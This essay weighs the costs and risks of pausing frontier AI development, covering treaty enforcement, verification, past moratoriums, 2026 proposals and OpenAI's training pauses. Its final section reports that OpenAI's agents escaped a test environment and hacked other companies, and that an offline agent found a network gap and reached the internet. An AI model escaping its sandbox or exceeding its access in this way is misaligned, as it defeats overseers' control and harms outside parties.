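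Any treaty needs a way to respond if a country expels the inspectors. Carlsmith thinks the response may have to be a threat of cyberattacks or military strikes on data centers, and that the more a slowdown depends on force, the greater the risk of war between great powers. Such a conflict would be worse than an ordinary crisis if the countries had new weapons designed with AI.

In the standard case, a 23-year pause is better than launching today unless enforcing it raises background risk from 0.1% a year to about 0.4% or more. But if safety progress is only 1% a year, even a small increase in background risk would remove the reason to wait.

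The risk of war under a slowdown has to be compared with the risk under a race, which could also cause a war if one country attacked to stop another from gaining overwhelming military power. Carlsmith notes that even governments unconvinced by warnings about losing control of AI might join a slowdown to avoid such a war. It is therefore unclear whether an agreement would raise or lower the risk of war. An agreement would probably lower the risk if both great powers wanted it, but could easily raise the risk if a single power imposed it.

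Inspecting data centers is much easier than inspecting research. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could require companies to declare. He estimates that verification equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars. But governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening to be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms. That surveillance could help a government hold on to power permanently, so a very strict slowdown could create another existential risk while reducing the one from AI.

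Arms control offers examples of success and failure. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify limits on complex technology. But it warns that such verification systems took decades to build and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Carlsmith points to the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no effective verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years while it was a party to that treaty.

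### Pauses that end too soon or never

Some past moratoriums were temporary, and others became permanent. In 1974 biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules. In 2011 Germany shut several nuclear reactors for a planned three months, but the country then abandoned nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and within two months exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

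AI offers much larger rewards for breaking a pause than recombinant DNA did in 1974, so a pause on AI is more likely to collapse early, and a permanent one would be harder to maintain. A change of president could end an agreement. But a pause meant to be short could last if nobody could prove that AI was safe, or if voters came to value the jobs the pause protected.

Restarting AI development is particularly hard under an international agreement. Before approving a new system, a neutral body would have to examine how it works. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it shows such a body will reach China, and that China will use it in secret projects. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree to stop than on how to start again. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by making companies publish their research, but the leading country would then lose its lead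 in algorithms.

The danger of pausing too long depends on background risk. In the standard case, a pause could last about a century before it became worse than launching on the first day. If background risk is 0.5% a year, that limit falls to about 18 years.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan for lacking real decision procedures. The plan describes in detail how each country would watch and threaten the other, but that is only half of a deal. It would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved the safety problem, which protects against a premature launch but lets background risk build up without limit.

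### What people proposed in 2026

Most prominent proposals in 2026 called for the ability to slow down later. In its June essay, Anthropic called for the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, and said it expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wrote that a credible pause would have to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries, with terms specifying what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Four months earlier, Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause if its models became too capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

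Anthropic thinks extra time would probably be good if a slowdown worked, but stresses that the least cautious developers might catch up. A pause by one laboratory could start immediately, though it would mainly change which developer was ahead.

In July the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a ten-year delay. Its authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, so by his figures the delay would be worthwhile even if ten years of background risk added a percentage point.

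He also expects the plan to delay few of AI's ordinary benefits. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. This kind of slowdown delays superintelligence while allowing most of the wealth and medicine that weaker systems could provide.

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, which contains no demand for a slowdown now and no estimate of what would be lost in one. Dean Ball of OpenAI,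 who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

Nate Soares thought the statement was too mild because it refers to unspecified "emerging risks" when many experts fear that AI could destroy civilization. But because it was vague, people with very different estimates of launch risk could agree to prepare the ways to slow AI development that Carlsmith wants.

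IFP, a technology policy think tank, later examined the statement and put more weight on the drawbacks of slowing AI, which could delay economic growth and new cures. IFP therefore proposes to limit only the automated research that seems likely to pose severe risks, and to move the people and computing power from that research to safety research, defenses, and wider use of existing AI. It also warns that without preparation, a frightening incident could lead to badly designed measures such as a broad ban on new data centers. Axios adds a financial cost, since roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

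These are mostly losses of income, health and national advantage. They matter, but they can't be compared directly with a fall in launch risk. That comparison also requires knowing how much existential risk each year of delay would add, which Carlsmith tries to estimate with his 0.1%.

In September, OpenAI said it would press for mandatory national safety rules and compatible international approaches to measuring AI's capabilities and managing its risks. Common measurements would make it easier to agree on when a slowdown should start and end, but any rule would still need a way to detect violations.

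### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). In July the company had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models intended for release. Another large training run stayed on hold.

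Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI's announcement, that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down.

The second pause was broader. On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further. Work restarted on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

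The two pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop valuable work without a law or a treaty, even while preparing to sell shares to the public. The September pause also shows that a company can make restarting depend on specific checks and then restart. This is weak evidence against the fear that any pause will become permanent, because a company that loses money every day has far more reason to restart than a cautious regulator would.

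The pauses provide very little evidence about whether years of delay would make AI safer. Eleven days is enough to repair a known fault, but not to learn whether a model hides its intentions. The September incident came about a month after OpenAI had announced new protections, so even the repairs from the first pause left a serious gap. The pauses also didn't test the main dangers of a long slowdown. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, 11 days add only 0.003 percentage points. Rivals had little time to overtake OpenAI, few new chips could accumulate, and no government had to enforce anything.

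Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. In a better test of a longer slowdown, several competing companies would stop the same work for a few months, let outsiders check that they had stopped, and restart under rules agreed beforehand. That would show whether rivals can trust each other to hold back, but not whether they could keep holding back for ten years.
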